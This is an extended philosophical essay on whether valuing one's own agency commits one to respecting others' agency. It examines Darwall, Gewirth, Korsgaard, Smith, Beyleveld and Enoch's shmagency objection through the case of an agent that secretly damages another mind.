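Moreover, nobody makes the demand in our case. Darwall thinks this doesn't matter as long as someone could legitimately make it, so he can say that slave owners had an obligation not to keep slaves even where their society allowed it. When a victim can't speak, he thinks the moral community can make the demand on its behalf, and he means an ideal community, not any actual group. Stern asks whether an ideal demand can create an actual obligation any more than a contract nobody signed can.

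*Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a related tension between two of Darwall's central claims: that addressing a demand to people gives them reasons they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. Our agent receives no demand from its victim. If the demand would create the reason, the agent doesn't yet have one. If the agent already has the reason, that reason comes from the victim's authority, which exists before any dealings between agents. The second answer is better for Darwall, but it makes his view resemble a theory of rights, and he then has to explain where the authority comes from.

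Darwall's explanation at least correctly identifies what is wrong with the secret damage. People can make moral demands on each other only if they are able to hold themselves responsible, and Darwall infers that, other things being equal, we must not take this ability away from anyone. The secret damage takes it away permanently. But this argument, too, applies only to people who make moral demands. Darwall grants that Hume's sensible knave could accept his whole analysis of moral obligation and still deny that it gives anyone a genuine reason to act.

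Our agent may find it harder than the knave to stay out of the practice. Suppose it tries to make its profit by selling something, and the buyer refuses to pay. If it protests that the buyer owes it the money, it claims authority over the buyer and expects the buyer to treat that claim as a reason to pay. According to Darwall, it can do this only by treating the buyer as an equal, and it should then recognise the same authority in any other free and rational agent, including the mind it damaged. The agent could answer that it didn't mean the protest and talks about debts only because buyers respond to such talk. If an agent only ever bluffs like this, or can take its profit without asking anyone for anything, it makes no claim that Darwall's argument could start from.

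## Does valuing my own agency commit me to respecting yours?

Darwall's argument does not apply to an agent that never sincerely demands anything of anyone. Such an agent still has purposes, though, so the arguments of Gewirth, Korsgaard and Smith can apply to it. Gewirth concludes that it must value its freedom and well-being, Korsgaard its humanity, and Smith its capacities to know the world and get what it wants. Even if they are right, they still have to show that the agent must value the same thing in the mind it is about to damage.

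### The gap

Even if each agent must value its own agency, it doesn't follow that each agent must value every agent's agency. Similarly, "everyone must brush their own teeth" does not entail "everyone must brush everyone's teeth". In a world with only two agents, where each must value its own agency but need not value the other's, the premise is true and the conclusion is false.

Suppose Iris and Omar have a disease that will soon destroy their ability to form purposes but leave their bodies alive. The only remaining dose of the cure is in a clinic across the valley, and both set off to get it. Like the two sailors with one plank, each can accept that the other has just as good a reason to get there first, but they are still competing for the dose.

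One might object that this is a fair race, which ordinary morality allows both of them to run. So suppose Iris wins and finds that the clinic has two doses after all. If she had to value Omar's agency, she would have to leave one for him. But so far she has only accepted that he has a reason to want it. She can accept this and still pour the second dose down the sink without contradicting herself, though most people would think her a monster.

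Korsgaard admits that although consistency can make me accept that your desires give you reasons, just as mine give me reasons, our reasons might still leave us "eternally at odds". She follows Nagel in using "egoist" for someone who thinks of reasons as a kind of private property. Such an egoist may be devoted to his friends. But he needs a special reason, such as friendship or a contract, to take anyone else's reasons into account, and our agent has no such connection with its victim.

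### If agency is enough for my right

Gewirth's universalisation step relies on a principle that nobody disputes. If a mushroom is poisonous because it contains a certain toxin, every mushroom with as much of it is poisonous too. Likewise, if I have a right simply because I am an agent, every agent has that right. The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted this step, although he rejected arguments like Gewirth's in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

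What follows from the principle depends on what we apply it to. If being a citizen is enough to give me a vote, it is enough to give you one, and the officials who count mine must count yours. If being a parent is enough to give me a reason to put my child first, it is enough to give you a reason to put your child first, but it gives me no reason to put yours first. Gewirth needs the agent's claim on its own behalf to be like the vote. If it is more like the parent's reason, universalising it takes us back to Iris and Omar.

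Williams thought the mistake occurs earlier, when the agent first claims a right. An agent must want its freedom, so it can't sensibly make a rule that allows others to take it away. But it doesn't have to make a rule. It can regard interference as neither permitted nor forbidden, and resist when someone interferes. Williams added that if wanting my freedom gave me a right to it, wanting my particular projects to succeed should give me a right to their success, since I want that just as much. But a politician doesn't have a right to win an election just because she badly wants to.

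Beyleveld answers the point about projects well in *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013). He says an agent ought to protect its freedom because freedom is a necessary means to all its purposes, not just because it wants freedom. This reasoning doesn't apply to the politician, who can lose the election and still pursue other purposes.

Beyleveld is less convincing about the agent who refuses to make a rule. He considers the views I could take of interference against my will. If I think others must interfere, or have a right to, I ought to want them to. If I think interference is neither permitted nor forbidden, I am free not to oppose it. But I have already accepted that I must oppose it. The only view left is that others must not interfere, which amounts to claiming a right.

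This argument treats the absence of a rule against interference as permission to interfere. But if someone thinks that no rule forbids or permits interference, her own needs can still determine whether she should resist it. A goalkeeper must try to stop the ball, but she doesn't think the striker ought not to shoot. In Hohfeld's terms, they both have privileges and neither has a claim. The agent Williams describes sees its whole life this way.

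### Beyleveld's argument from mutual recognition

Beyleveld has another argument that doesn't need the agent to claim a right first. Albert and Brenda must each defend their own conditions of agency simply because they are agents. Beyleveld concludes that they have the same reason, not merely similar ones. Agency itself gives each of them supreme authority over what to do with their own person. Because Albert accepts this authority in his own case, he must accept it in Brenda's. If he damages her mind against her will, he puts his will in place of hers.

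Beyleveld considers an objection for which he cites Colin Davies. An earthquake could also leave Brenda unable to defend herself, and we would not say it had defied her authority, only that she no longer has to do what she can't do. According to the objection, Albert could say the same about damage he causes. Beyleveld replies that Albert, unlike an earthquake, acts on his will, so he would be treating Brenda's authority over herself as dependent on his wishes, which is incoherent if her will is supreme.

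But preventing someone from doing something is different from claiming authority over what she ought to do. If I buy the last loaf in the shop, you can't carry out your decision to buy bread, but I haven't claimed any say over what you should eat. Albert can agree that Brenda ought to defend herself for as long as she can, while making it impossible for her to do so. If "supreme authority" means that others have to defer to whoever has it, Albert has not yet accepted that anyone has it, including himself.

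The claim that Albert and Brenda have the same reason is also ambiguous. Two fathers waiting outside a school have the same reason to be there, in that each has a child inside, but this doesn't give either of them a reason to collect the other's child. Albert might try to sharpen the difference by defining an agent as the one being who must value Albert's purposes. Beyleveld rightly answers that Albert then couldn't imagine other agents. Albert has to see himself as one of many beings who must each value their own purposes. But he can accept this and still value only his own purposes.

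Williams had a more general worry. An argument that begins with what a particular person needs may bind that person, but it will not extend to the needs of others. One that begins with what we would accept as purely rational agents may extend to everyone, but "there is no way of being a rational agent and no more." Beyleveld replies that Albert can't be the particular agent he is without being an agent, so whatever binds agents as such binds him. This is true, but it leaves open whether agents as such are bound to respect other agents.

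In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld identifies the principle Gewirth needs, which is that we must act in accord with the commitments every agent has to accept, whether they are our own or someone else's. Beyleveld thinks this principle follows from the idea of an agent. If the objections above are right, it does not, and Gewirth has to add it as a premise.

The principle requires fairly little. Albert doesn't have to help Brenda with her stamp collection or adopt her other purposes, because she could give those up and still be an agent. The principle also helps answer Korsgaard's complaint that arguments of this kind show only that I have a duty to myself to treat you well. Beyleveld points out that Brenda can release Albert from his duty by consenting to the interference, and concludes that he owes the duty to her. This is plausible, since I can't usually release you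 from a duty you owe to yourself.

### Reasons and private languages

In her 1992 lectures, Korsgaard argues that I need no extra step to get from my reasons to yours, because reasons were never private. She models this on an argument by Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose I call one of my sensations "S", and nobody could describe it in any other way, even as a tickle or an itch. I say "S" whenever I have the sensation that makes me feel like saying it. Nothing could show that I had used the word wrongly, so I can't use it rightly either, and it has no meaning.

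Korsgaard takes Wittgenstein's private language argument to show that meaning requires a lawgiver, who lays down how to use a word, and a citizen, who may fail to obey. She thinks reasons require both too. If the rain is a reason to take an umbrella, then someone ought to take one because of the rain, and they must be able to fail to do so. She thinks a reason that I couldn't in principle share with anyone would be as impossible as a private language.

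Korsgaard supports this with observations about how we respond to each other. Words in a language you know are almost impossible to hear as mere noise. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you will probably picture one before you have decided whether to cooperate. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me. When a student asks whether you are free and you arrange to meet at three the next day, she thinks it natural to say that you and the student have made one decision together. An egoist would have to say that each of you consulted your private reasons and announced results that happened to match.

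She then imagines you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise you would resent it and think the other person was obligated to stop. In thinking this, you make yourself a law to others just because you are someone. The stranger is someone too, so you have to stop. Korsgaard thinks an animal's cry can obligate us in the same way. She regards pain as an animal's perception that it has a reason to change its condition, and a cry as an expression of that reason.

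### What it takes to share a reason

This argument has had many critics. The main problem is that a reason can be shareable without everybody having it. A wartime codebreaker who intercepts an order to the enemy's submarines can understand it and see why their captains have reason to obey it, but she has no reason to obey it herself. Iris and Omar can likewise explain their reasons to each other fully without either taking on the other's reasons. Wittgenstein's argument rules out reasons that nobody else could understand, and an egoist doesn't need such reasons.

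Korsgaard also says that in the case of reasons, the lawgiver and the citizen are two parts of one person, the self that thinks and the self that acts. If so, a person can make reasons for herself without anyone else. Korsgaard adds that I must be able to bind another person in the same way I bind myself. But if this means only that you could adopt my principle, it doesn't follow that I have any authority to make you adopt it.

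In a footnote, she explains that other people's needs and demands are, strictly speaking, what Kant calls incentives. We consider them as possible reasons, just as we do our own desires. This is more believable than the claim that a shout in the street immediately creates an obligation, but it means that an agent could consider the stranger's plea, reject it and carry on. We would still need an argument that rejecting it was wrong.

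Her example of the tormentor seems to supply one. But the example works only if you would resent being tormented, not merely hate it and fight back. Williams's agent would fight back without thinking that its tormentor had any obligation to stop, so its answer to the question about changing places would not help the stranger. If you think that anyone who torments you is violating an obligation, you have already claimed something very like a right.

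Beyleveld rejects Korsgaard's argument for a related reason. He says she uses Wittgenstein only to show that if I understand your words, I must recognise you as someone. If I already think I am a law to others simply because I am someone, then I must accept that you are a law to me, by the same logic that Gewirth uses. But recognising you won't make me think that being someone makes me a law to others. On his view, her argument gives us a way to tell who is an agent but doesn't explain why agents bind one another.

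I think this criticism is correct, and it is especially clear in the case of the secret damage. Our agent knows that its victim has purposes, because it is planning to destroy the victim's ability to form them. The victim never speaks to it, but even if they talked at length, the agent would only learn more about a fact it already accepts.

### The citizen's vote

Korsgaard also argues for the same conclusion without relying on Wittgenstein. In "Kant's Formula of Humanity" (1986), she says that if my power of rational choice makes me a source of value, I must regard anyone else with that power as a source of value too. In a later essay, she compares this to the right to vote. If I say I may vote here because I am a citizen, it makes no sense for me to deny that you may vote if you are a citizen too. Similarly, if my humanity entitles me to treat my ends as good, yours must entitle you to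 do the same.

This is the kind of argument that she had criticised in Gewirth, and it is better than the argument about private languages because it addresses why agents bind one another. It still leaves open what an agent's standing is. It could be like a voter's standing, since my vote counts because an electoral law covering all citizens tells officials to count it. But the agent's power to give itself reasons may be more like a hiker's power to choose her route. If you and I choose different paths, each of us has a reason to take our own. I can accept that we have the same power of choice without deciding whether I may block your path.

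Korsgaard's more recent position makes this problem worse. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, reports that Korsgaard no longer relies on the general claim that whatever makes value possible must itself have value, and now says that valuing anything else presupposes valuing ourselves. This avoids Langton's objection about manure and roses. But if I know only that I value myself whenever I value something, I can infer only that you value yourself. I would have good reason to expect your humanity to have value in itself if I knew that mine did.

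Critics have also asked how anyone could fail to respect humanity if humanity is just the capacity to act for reasons. Imprisoning someone leaves that capacity intact, since she can still reflect on what to do. If someone kills her, the capacity is gone, and there seems to be nothing left to respect. Our agent could use the same excuse, since the victim won't be an agent after the damage.

Korsgaard's comparison suggests a reply. Suppose an official secretly strips a woman of her citizenship on the morning of an election. He can't defend himself by saying that she isn't a citizen and so has no right to vote, because he wronged her while she still was one. This reply works only because we assume that citizens have a claim to remain citizens. Korsgaard would need to show that an agent has a claim to remain an agent, not only that others must respect its choices while it can make them. Gewirth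 has less trouble here, because people can obviously take away the goods he protects.

### Smith on relying on other people

Smith says the holy grail of moral philosophy is to show that we would all choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances. He therefore can't just assume that rational agents care about one another, and Davis quotes a 2011 paper in which he tries to establish it. An ideal agent can fully and reliably form beliefs for good reasons. Others could prevent this, for instance by lying to it or drugging it, so it has to rely on them not to interfere. They all rely on non-interference in the same way. Smith says that an agent that refused to interfere with its own thinking, but did not extend this concern to others, would be arbitrarily distinguishing its reliance on itself from its reliance on them.

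This argument combines claims about reliance and arbitrariness. The claim about reliance explains why I should want other people to leave me alone, but not why I should want to leave them alone, except perhaps to encourage them to return the favour. That would make non-interference part of a bargain, and because our agent acts in secret, nobody will retaliate if the agent breaks it.

Davis suggests a way to strengthen the claim, assuming that your capacities could come to depend on any other agent. He compares a group of agents who care only about the capacities of those near them with a group who care about everyone's. Members of the second group have more secure capacities, so he concludes that they are closer to the ideal. But each member is secure because the others care. In a town without thieves, my bicycle is safe because my neighbours are honest, not because I am. The comparison shows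 that it is good to live among agents who care about everyone, which even a thief could accept.

An agent might be so powerful that nobody could deceive it, injure it or take anything from it. It wouldn't rely on anyone's restraint, so it would seem to have no reason to care about anyone else's capacities. Smith could reply that an ideal agent does well in a wide range of possible circumstances, including some in which it is weak. On this view, even a powerful agent ought to have the desires that would serve it if it lost its power.

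I doubt this helps enough. An agent that wants to be secure in many possible situations can seek more power just as well as kinder neighbours, and power doesn't depend on what the neighbours decide. It could even become more secure by disabling any mind that might one day interfere with it, so if our agent thought its victim could become a rival, concern for its own capacities would give it an additional reason to do the damage. Smith would reject this conclusion, but he has to appeal to arbitrariness to avoid it.

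A distinction is arbitrary if it has no relevant difference behind it. Smith later described what he wants from an agent as "treating like cases alike" (quoted in Davis). Our agent can reply that the cases are not alike. To be good by Smith's standard, an agent needs its own capacities, including the ones it will have next year, but it can usually manage without a stranger's, so by that standard it matters a great deal whose capacities they are. Smith can still insist that it ought not to matter, but he needs a reason from outside this standard.

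### If I became somebody else

Smith has another argument, which doesn't depend on how strong the agent is. According to Davis, Smith argues that an agent's reasons to keep its rational capacities working would remain even if the agent changed so much while using them that it was no longer the same person.

Suppose Ana begins a thirty-year search to find out what happened to her brother. By the end, illness and memory loss have changed her so much that, on some theories of personal identity, the woman who finishes the search is a different person. The search can still succeed, but only if this woman weighs the evidence properly and Ana hasn't filled the archive with comforting forgeries. So Ana has the same reasons to protect her successor's thinking whether or not they are the same person. If she can have reason to protect the mind of someone else, then being a different person can't be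 what puts someone outside her concern.

This argument is more promising, because even the most powerful agent depends on whoever finishes what it starts. It also creates a problem for an egoist who says he cares about his future only because it is his. But the successor, unlike a stranger across town, has inherited Ana's question, her notes and many of her beliefs. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that personal identity is not what matters, but he thought that psychological connections of this kind do matter. An egoist can agree with him and limit his concern to minds that continue his own. That would protect a few other minds, but not our agent's victim, which is continuing only its own plans.

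### Is the missing premise already moral?

Gewirth must assume that agents have to act in accord with one another's necessary commitments. Korsgaard, in her argument from citizenship, must assume that an agent's standing over its own choices also limits what others may do to it. Smith must assume that it makes no relevant difference whose capacities are at stake. Though worded differently, all three premises require an agent to accept that another's agency counts in its own decisions.

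Reason alone may seem to require me to respect your agency if I value my own. A scientist who trusts a thermometer reading more only because she took it herself is being irrational, whether or not she is also being unfair to her colleagues. If "it's mine" is a bad reason for believing something, it seems to be a bad reason for doing something too.

The comparison helps, but I don't think it settles the matter. Two scientists who measure the temperature of a lake are trying to answer the same question, so each reading is evidence for both. Iris and Omar can agree on every fact and still have different questions, because Iris is asking what she should do and Omar what he should do. They would share a question if both had to ask who should get the dose. But an egoist can reasonably want to know why he has to ask that, and "because Omar matters as much as you do" is a moral answer.

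So the premise that other people's agency counts is already moral, at least in the sense that someone who doubts all moral claims on him can doubt it too. But it is only part of morality, and it doesn't presuppose sympathy. Nor does it presuppose a list of rights, since the arguments from agency can help work out what that list should contain. A person who feels nothing for others but accepts that their agency counts has a good reason not to damage anyone's mind.

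An agent can consistently reject the premise, but only if it also applies that view to how others treat it. If somebody secretly damaged its mind for profit, it could hate them and try to stop them, but it would have to say that they had done nothing wrong.

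## Why should anyone care about being an agent?

Suppose someone proved that valuing one's own agency requires respecting the agency of others, so that whoever destroys another mind for profit fails as an agent. That agent could still ask why it should care about failing as an agent. Someone who moves a rook diagonally fails at chess, but this matters only if he has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. If he is right, constitutivists can't explain why the norms of agency have authority, however much morality they derive from them.

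### Enoch's shmagent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, grants his opponents nearly everything they want. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some aim defines agency, so nothing that lacks this aim is an agent. For Korsgaard, it is the aim of making oneself into a unified whole.
2. Norms follow from this aim, perhaps including all of morality.
3. The norms that define an activity give someone reasons only if she has a reason to take part in it. If the building is about to collapse, a chess player has no reason to stay and make the best move on the board.
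4. The norms of agency therefore give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
5. That reason can't come from the norms of agency, because they don't give her any reasons until she has it.

So constitutivism can't fully explain where reasons come from. At most it establishes conditional claims, such as "if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to leave other minds alone".

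Enoch accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument and bases the third on a comparison with games. He illustrates the problem with a shmagent, a being very like an agent but without the aim that defines agency. When a constitutivist points out that the shmagent can't act without aiming at self-constitution, it replies that it doesn't care about acting and is "perfectly happy performing shmactions."

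The shmagent could believe that morality binds everyone and deny only that morality's authority comes from agency, as Ferrero (2009) points out in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*.

### Can anyone ask the question from outside?

Korsgaard would reject the comparison with chess because we are "condemned to choice and action". You can stop playing chess, but deciding to do nothing is still a choice about what to do.

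Ferrero makes this more precise. Every other activity falls within agency, and so do the decisions to start or stop one. Agency is also closed under reflection, meaning that we use it even when we ask whether to be agents. A chess player can leave the board to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can put agency aside while weighing the reasons for and against it. So a being that asks for a reason to be an agent already is one. A being with no concern for agency doesn't ask for anything, and if it happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, Ferrero says, it would trouble constitutivists no more than a parrot reciting it.

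Velleman replies similarly, asking whether the shmagent is trying to choose between agency and shmagency or to make an "autonomish shmoice" between them. If it is choosing, it is an agent, and if it is making a shmoice, we have no idea what would count as an answer.

Enoch had already argued that even if nobody can leave the game of agency, one can still play it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers that this makes sense only for ordinary games. A woman forced at gunpoint to go through the motions of chess may make every move correctly without really playing, since she doesn't care about winning. But pretending is itself acting on purpose, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

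That is true of pretending, but there are other ways to take part under protest. A conscript who hates the army really marches and tries to keep in step, but he may think the army's standards give him no reason to do so beyond avoiding punishment. An agent could likewise aim at self-constitution because it can't help it, yet see no further point in succeeding.

Enoch develops this thought in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), where he concedes that we can't avoid being agents. He says that inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is no better, "not even the tiniest little bit", than inferring it from "you actually do this". A man might have a compulsion to count the lamp posts on every street he walks down. He aims to count them all, and he can't stop. If he misses one, he has failed by the standard of what he is doing, but he doesn't seem to have any reason to go back and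 count it. If anything, his inability to stop makes it odder to tell him that he ought to count, since we don't usually tell people that they ought to do what they can't avoid doing.

Enoch also argues that the shmagent represents a problem in our own beliefs about reasons, not a real opponent we could defeat by pointing out a contradiction. A man who shouts that nobody should ever shout is a hypocrite, but he may be right. Similarly, someone who uses her agency to question the authority of agency may have asked a good question.

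Ferrero accepts that his argument disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting it. He compares it to arguments against scepticism about the external world that are meant to show that we can't think without believing in physical objects. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that such arguments establish only what we have to believe, not what is true. Gewirth's argument has the same limitation, since it concludes only that every agent must accept that all agents have rights. Ferrero allows that beings with radically different minds might be able to hold the sceptic's view, but he thinks it would still be significant to show that we could never be persuaded of it while reasoning correctly. That would be significant, but the argument shows it only for the norms that an agent relies on when it asks for reasons, and our agent can ask for reasons without relying on any norm against damaging minds.

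### Authority without inescapability

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, defends constitutivism but thinks that inescapability was always the wrong basis for it. We escape from agency every night by falling asleep. Leaving agency on purpose requires one last action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable. I also have to do something in my office before I can leave it, such as standing up, but I can still leave, and I can sensibly ask whether to stay.

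Agents can therefore ask whether to go on being agents, and sometimes they should not. A prisoner might have good reason to knock himself out before an interrogation. Enoch suggested that a norm of agency would undermine itself if it sometimes required us to give agency up. Silverstein replies that the norm's authority never depended on agency being good. Suppose the norm required us to get as much pleasure as possible. People who concentrate hard on enjoying themselves often enjoy themselves less, so the norm would sometimes require them to stop pursuing pleasure, and it would still be what made stopping right.

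Silverstein thinks the question has no meaning if it comes from a being that isn't an agent, because only agents can act and so only agents can have reasons for action. You become an agent again when you wake up, but you don't do it for a reason, and nobody would demand one. Enoch could reply that a shmagent at least has reasons for shmactions. But we could also invent the word "raction" for whatever rocks do, and this wouldn't show that rocks have reasons for their ractions. Ferrero compares Enoch's description of a shmagent to an old joke that explains the telegraph as a very long dog whose tail wags in Springfield when you pat its head in Boston, and then explains radio as the same thing without the dog. Enoch's description similarly takes away what makes something an agent without explaining what remains.

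Silverstein believes that norms of agency have authority because of what a reason is. On his view, to be a reason for action just is to be suitably related to the aim that defines agency. Once we know this, we don't need another norm to explain why we should follow the norms of agency. He notes that Enoch himself allows for an explanation of this kind.

The philosopher Hille Paakkunainen thinks constitutivists don't have to show that the shmagent's question is meaningless, and can admit that there may be no reason to be an agent. A ball is round because of how its particles are arranged, and we can explain its roundness this way without citing another round thing. Similarly, agency could explain our reasons without any prior reason to be agents. A prior reason wouldn't help constitutivists anyway. If it came from outside agency, constitutivism would not explain all our reasons, and if it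 came from agency, we would still need to know how agency produces reasons.

This is the best answer to Enoch because it challenges his third step, on which everything else depends. The norms of chess need support from outside chess, but it doesn't follow that the norms of agency need support from outside agency. Enoch can reply that he has never seen a set of defining norms that supports itself, and that constitutivists want to stop at a fact about what agents are like, where he would stop at a reason. This repeats Hume's demand for an explanation of "ought". Paakkunainen agrees that constitutivists must provide the explanation, but points out that they already had to before anyone mentioned shmagents.

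Silverstein's explanation starts from the difference between agency and chess. We can ask what a woman has reason to do without thinking of her as a chess player, but we can't ask it without thinking of her as an agent. That seems right, but it shows only that anyone who has reasons is an agent. It doesn't show that being an agent is what makes something a reason. Only a driver can have a reason to brake, but when a child runs into the road, the reason to brake is that the child is there, not anything about being a driver.

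### Too thin or too rich

Even if the norms of agency have authority, someone still has to show that they forbid the secret damage. To carry out its plan, our agent must have purposes, form beliefs about how to achieve them, and take the necessary steps. It would have to do all this even to find out whether it had reason to do something else. But the norms of this minimal kind of agency forbid only incompetence. Korsgaard and Smith describe agents that must meet much higher standards, which might forbid the damage, but our agent seems able to plan, act and ask for reasons without being an agent of that sort.

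Evan Tiffany accuses constitutivists of concealing this difficulty by using "agency" in two senses. Leffler (2019) reports in *New Shmagency Worries* that Tiffany agrees with Ferrero that nobody can ask for reasons from outside agency, but argues that this is true only of minimal agency, whereas constitutivists derive their norms from a richer kind.

Paul Katsafanas looks for a middle position between the two. He bases the authority of norms on inescapability, and holds that if every action aims at something, then achieving it is a standard of success for every action. Following Nietzsche, he thinks that our actions aim at power, by which he means meeting resistance and overcoming it. A keen climber, for example, would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit because she wants to overcome the difficulty of the climb. This standard has more content than a requirement to take effective means.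 But it is not obvious that everything we do aims at overcoming resistance, since someone who scratches an itch would be happy for it to go away at once. The standard also doesn't protect our agent's victim. Judged by it alone, the main thing wrong with the secret damage might be that the victim offered too little resistance. Katsafanas uses the standard to assess the other values we hold, so he doesn't have to approve of the damage, but his objection to it would have to come from those other values.

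Leffler thinks Tiffany begs the question, because constitutivists deny that minimal agency exists. If Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without being governed by the categorical imperative, our agent is already committed to it. Leffler therefore lets constitutivists define agency however they like, and imagines beings that don't fit the definition. His Martians do whatever their beliefs and desires lead them to do. His Saturnians have only one kind of mental state, which both represents the world and moves them to respond to it. Neither uses principles that could hold for everyone, so Korsgaard would have to say that they don't act.

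Yet Leffler's Martians are intelligent and well informed. A Martian notices that some facts count in favour of an option, weighs them, reaches a conclusion, and can explain itself. It seems to have reasons in the ordinary sense, so it could ask whether it has reason to become the sort of agent that Korsgaard describes. Perhaps humans could never become Martians, but Leffler thinks this doesn't matter, because a theory that explains our reasons and not theirs is probably wrong about what reasons are.

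This makes it harder to agree with Silverstein that a shmagent would be more like a squirrel than like us. Korsgaard could answer that a being that really weighs considerations must be following principles, so the Martians are agents. Leffler says it would take a lot of argument to show this, and the objections to Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing suggest that he is right. Our agent may well be like the Martians. It wants a profit, sees how to get it and has considered the risks, but nothing we know about it suggests that it is committed to the categorical imperative.

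Some philosophers avoid the problem by arguing that we ought to be agents of the richer kind, whether or not we could be anything else. Michael Bratman defends the norms of planning by arguing that following them helps us govern our own lives. Leffler also mentions Connie Rosati, who argues that if we thought about how different a shmagent's life would be, we would see how much more valuable agency is. These are sensible replies to a shmagent, but they rely on a value that agency itself doesn't supply, as Enoch said constitutivists would have to.

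A constitutivist who follows Hegel can give Leffler a different answer, that moral norms apply only to beings that have a will. A will includes desires and the ability to step back from any of them and choose between them. A being with both is free, and its actions succeed to the extent that it understands and expresses its own freedom. A cat that tricks two people into each feeding it breakfast has done nothing wrong, because it has no such will, but the norms do apply to a Martian that can choose which of its desires to act on. This is a reasonable way to decide who has obligations, but our agent could understand its own freedom and use it to plan the damage. As with the gap between Iris and Omar, it would still need to learn why its freedom requires it to respect anyone else's.

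### Is this just Aristotle?

In *Agency as Normative Kind*, Ventham (2025) argues that any constitutivism based on aims is a form of Aristotelianism. Aristotle thought that the characteristic activity of human beings is living by reason, and that a good human being does this well. He also thought that everything we do is ultimately for the sake of flourishing. Ventham eats porridge so that he can run, runs so that he will still be fit when he is older, and wants to be fit because it will make him happy. It would be strange to ask him why he wants to be happy.

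Katsafanas rejected Aristotle's approach by asking why he should care whether he was a defective example of his kind. Ventham notes that this closely resembles Enoch's question about agency, and he gives both the same answer, that we can't help aiming to be good examples of our kind. To explain why this is enough, he borrows a distinction from Katsafanas. The aim of an activity might give reasons only to people who already have a reason to take part, or to anyone who takes part. Enoch assumes the first, and Ventham thinks that constitutivists and Aristotelians both need the second.

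Ventham is persuasive about the resemblance, but the distinction only identifies what the two sides disagree about. The man who counts lamp posts takes part in an activity with an aim, but this alone hardly seems to give him a reason to count. Aristotle has a better case, because flourishing, unlike an accurate count of lamp posts, seems worth having. But then our reasons come from the value of flourishing, not from the fact that we can't avoid aiming at it.

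The comparison also creates a difficulty for constitutivists who want to derive morality from agency alone. Aristotelians think that what counts as flourishing depends on the kind of creature. Human beings live in families and cities and need other people's trust, so an Aristotelian can make a good case that they need justice too. That argument may not apply to an agent that lives alone and depends on nobody.

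In *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency*, a University of St Andrews thesis, Frank (2025) is sympathetic to Korsgaard but suggests that her theory would do better if it didn't assume a single capacity for rational agency. Frank proposes several, each with its own rational structure, and concludes that constitutivism can't answer every question about the nature of morality. Having several capacities is probably a more accurate picture of how people reason, but it makes our agent harder to criticise. If working out how to get what one wants and working out what one owes to others are separate capacities, an agent that can't avoid using the first might still do without the second.

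### Why care about sympathy or rights?

The other theories face the same challenge. In 1986, David Brink described an "amoralist" who accepts that there are moral facts but asks why he should care about them. Ventham illustrates this with Leo, who learns about a new charity at a dinner party and agrees that it is excellent. When its collectors knock on his door, he refuses to give. He can afford to, he isn't shy, and he still thinks the charity is excellent, but he doesn't see why he should give it money.

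A sentimentalist can say that Leo doesn't sincerely think it would be good to give, and is only repeating what other people call good. This may be true of Leo, but our agent may not make any moral judgements, sincere or not. If reasons depend on what an agent wants or feels, a sentimentalist has to admit that our agent has no reason to stop, as Hume nearly did with the sensible knave.

Blackburn's version of sentimentalism allows a firmer answer. If he is right that we answer moral questions with the feelings we have, a sentimentalist can sincerely tell the agent that it has a reason to leave the other mind alone. The agent will object that this only expresses how she feels. She can agree, and add that the reason is what the damage would do to the victim. But people who felt nothing for such victims could deny just as confidently, from their own feelings, that the agent had any such reason.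 She would think them wrong, but she couldn't point to anything they would have to accept.

The rights theorist's answer is shorter. If the agent asks why it should care about the victim's right, she can say that the right is itself a reason to leave the victim alone, whether or not the agent cares about it. The agent may find this unsatisfying, but Silverstein's answer has the same form. Both theorists identify a source of reasons and deny that it needs a further reason behind it. Her answer has the advantage of pointing to the victim, as we point to the child when someone asks why the driver should brake. Its weakness is that someone who believed the victim had no rights could answer just as briefly. Silverstein at least offers an account of what reasons are, which we can examine.

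Enoch's challenge is more embarrassing for constitutivists than for rights theorists or sentimentalists, because constitutivists promised more. Korsgaard and Smith hoped to start from something the agent already accepts or does, so that it couldn't reject their conclusion without giving up its own agency. Rights theorists don't usually claim that people who deny rights contradict themselves, and sentimentalists don't claim that the unfeeling are irrational.

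Constitutivists can keep part of their promise. If our agent asked why it should take the means to its ends while working hard to secure its profit, it would be relying on the norm it was questioning. People who ask why they should care about sympathy or rights don't rely on either when they ask. So constitutivists can defend at least one norm in a way their rivals can't, but our agent has to follow that norm anyway to do the damage.

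## Which minds are protected, and from which harms?

The secret damage is a favourable case for grounding obligation in agency, because the victim has purposes and loses the ability to form them. Many wrongs don't involve an agent losing that ability. Suppose a farmhand castrates a week-old piglet without pain relief, to save the price of the drug. The piglet tries to get away, but it can't ask itself whether getting away is worthwhile, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. A newborn baby isn't one either. Or suppose somebody secretly doses Nadia's tea so that her feet burn for an hour every evening. Nadia is an agent, but the pain doesn't stop her from doing her job, seeing her friends or planning her holidays.

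Critics object that an account based on agency protects only agents, and protects them only as agents. If so, it does not protect the piglet at all, and it protects Nadia's plans but does not protect her from pain.

### Kant's old dog

Kant accepts that we owe nothing to animals. In his lectures on ethics, he says that if a dog has served its master faithfully and is now too old to work, the master ought to keep it until it dies. A master who shoots the dog instead behaves badly, but he breaks no duty to the dog. In *Fellow Creatures*, a review of Korsgaard's 2018 book of the same name, Chignell (2020) explains that Kant thinks we owe our duties concerning animals to other people and to ourselves. We owe them to other people because they may own or need the animals, and to ourselves because cruelty to animals can make us insensitive to human suffering. Philosophers call these indirect duties.

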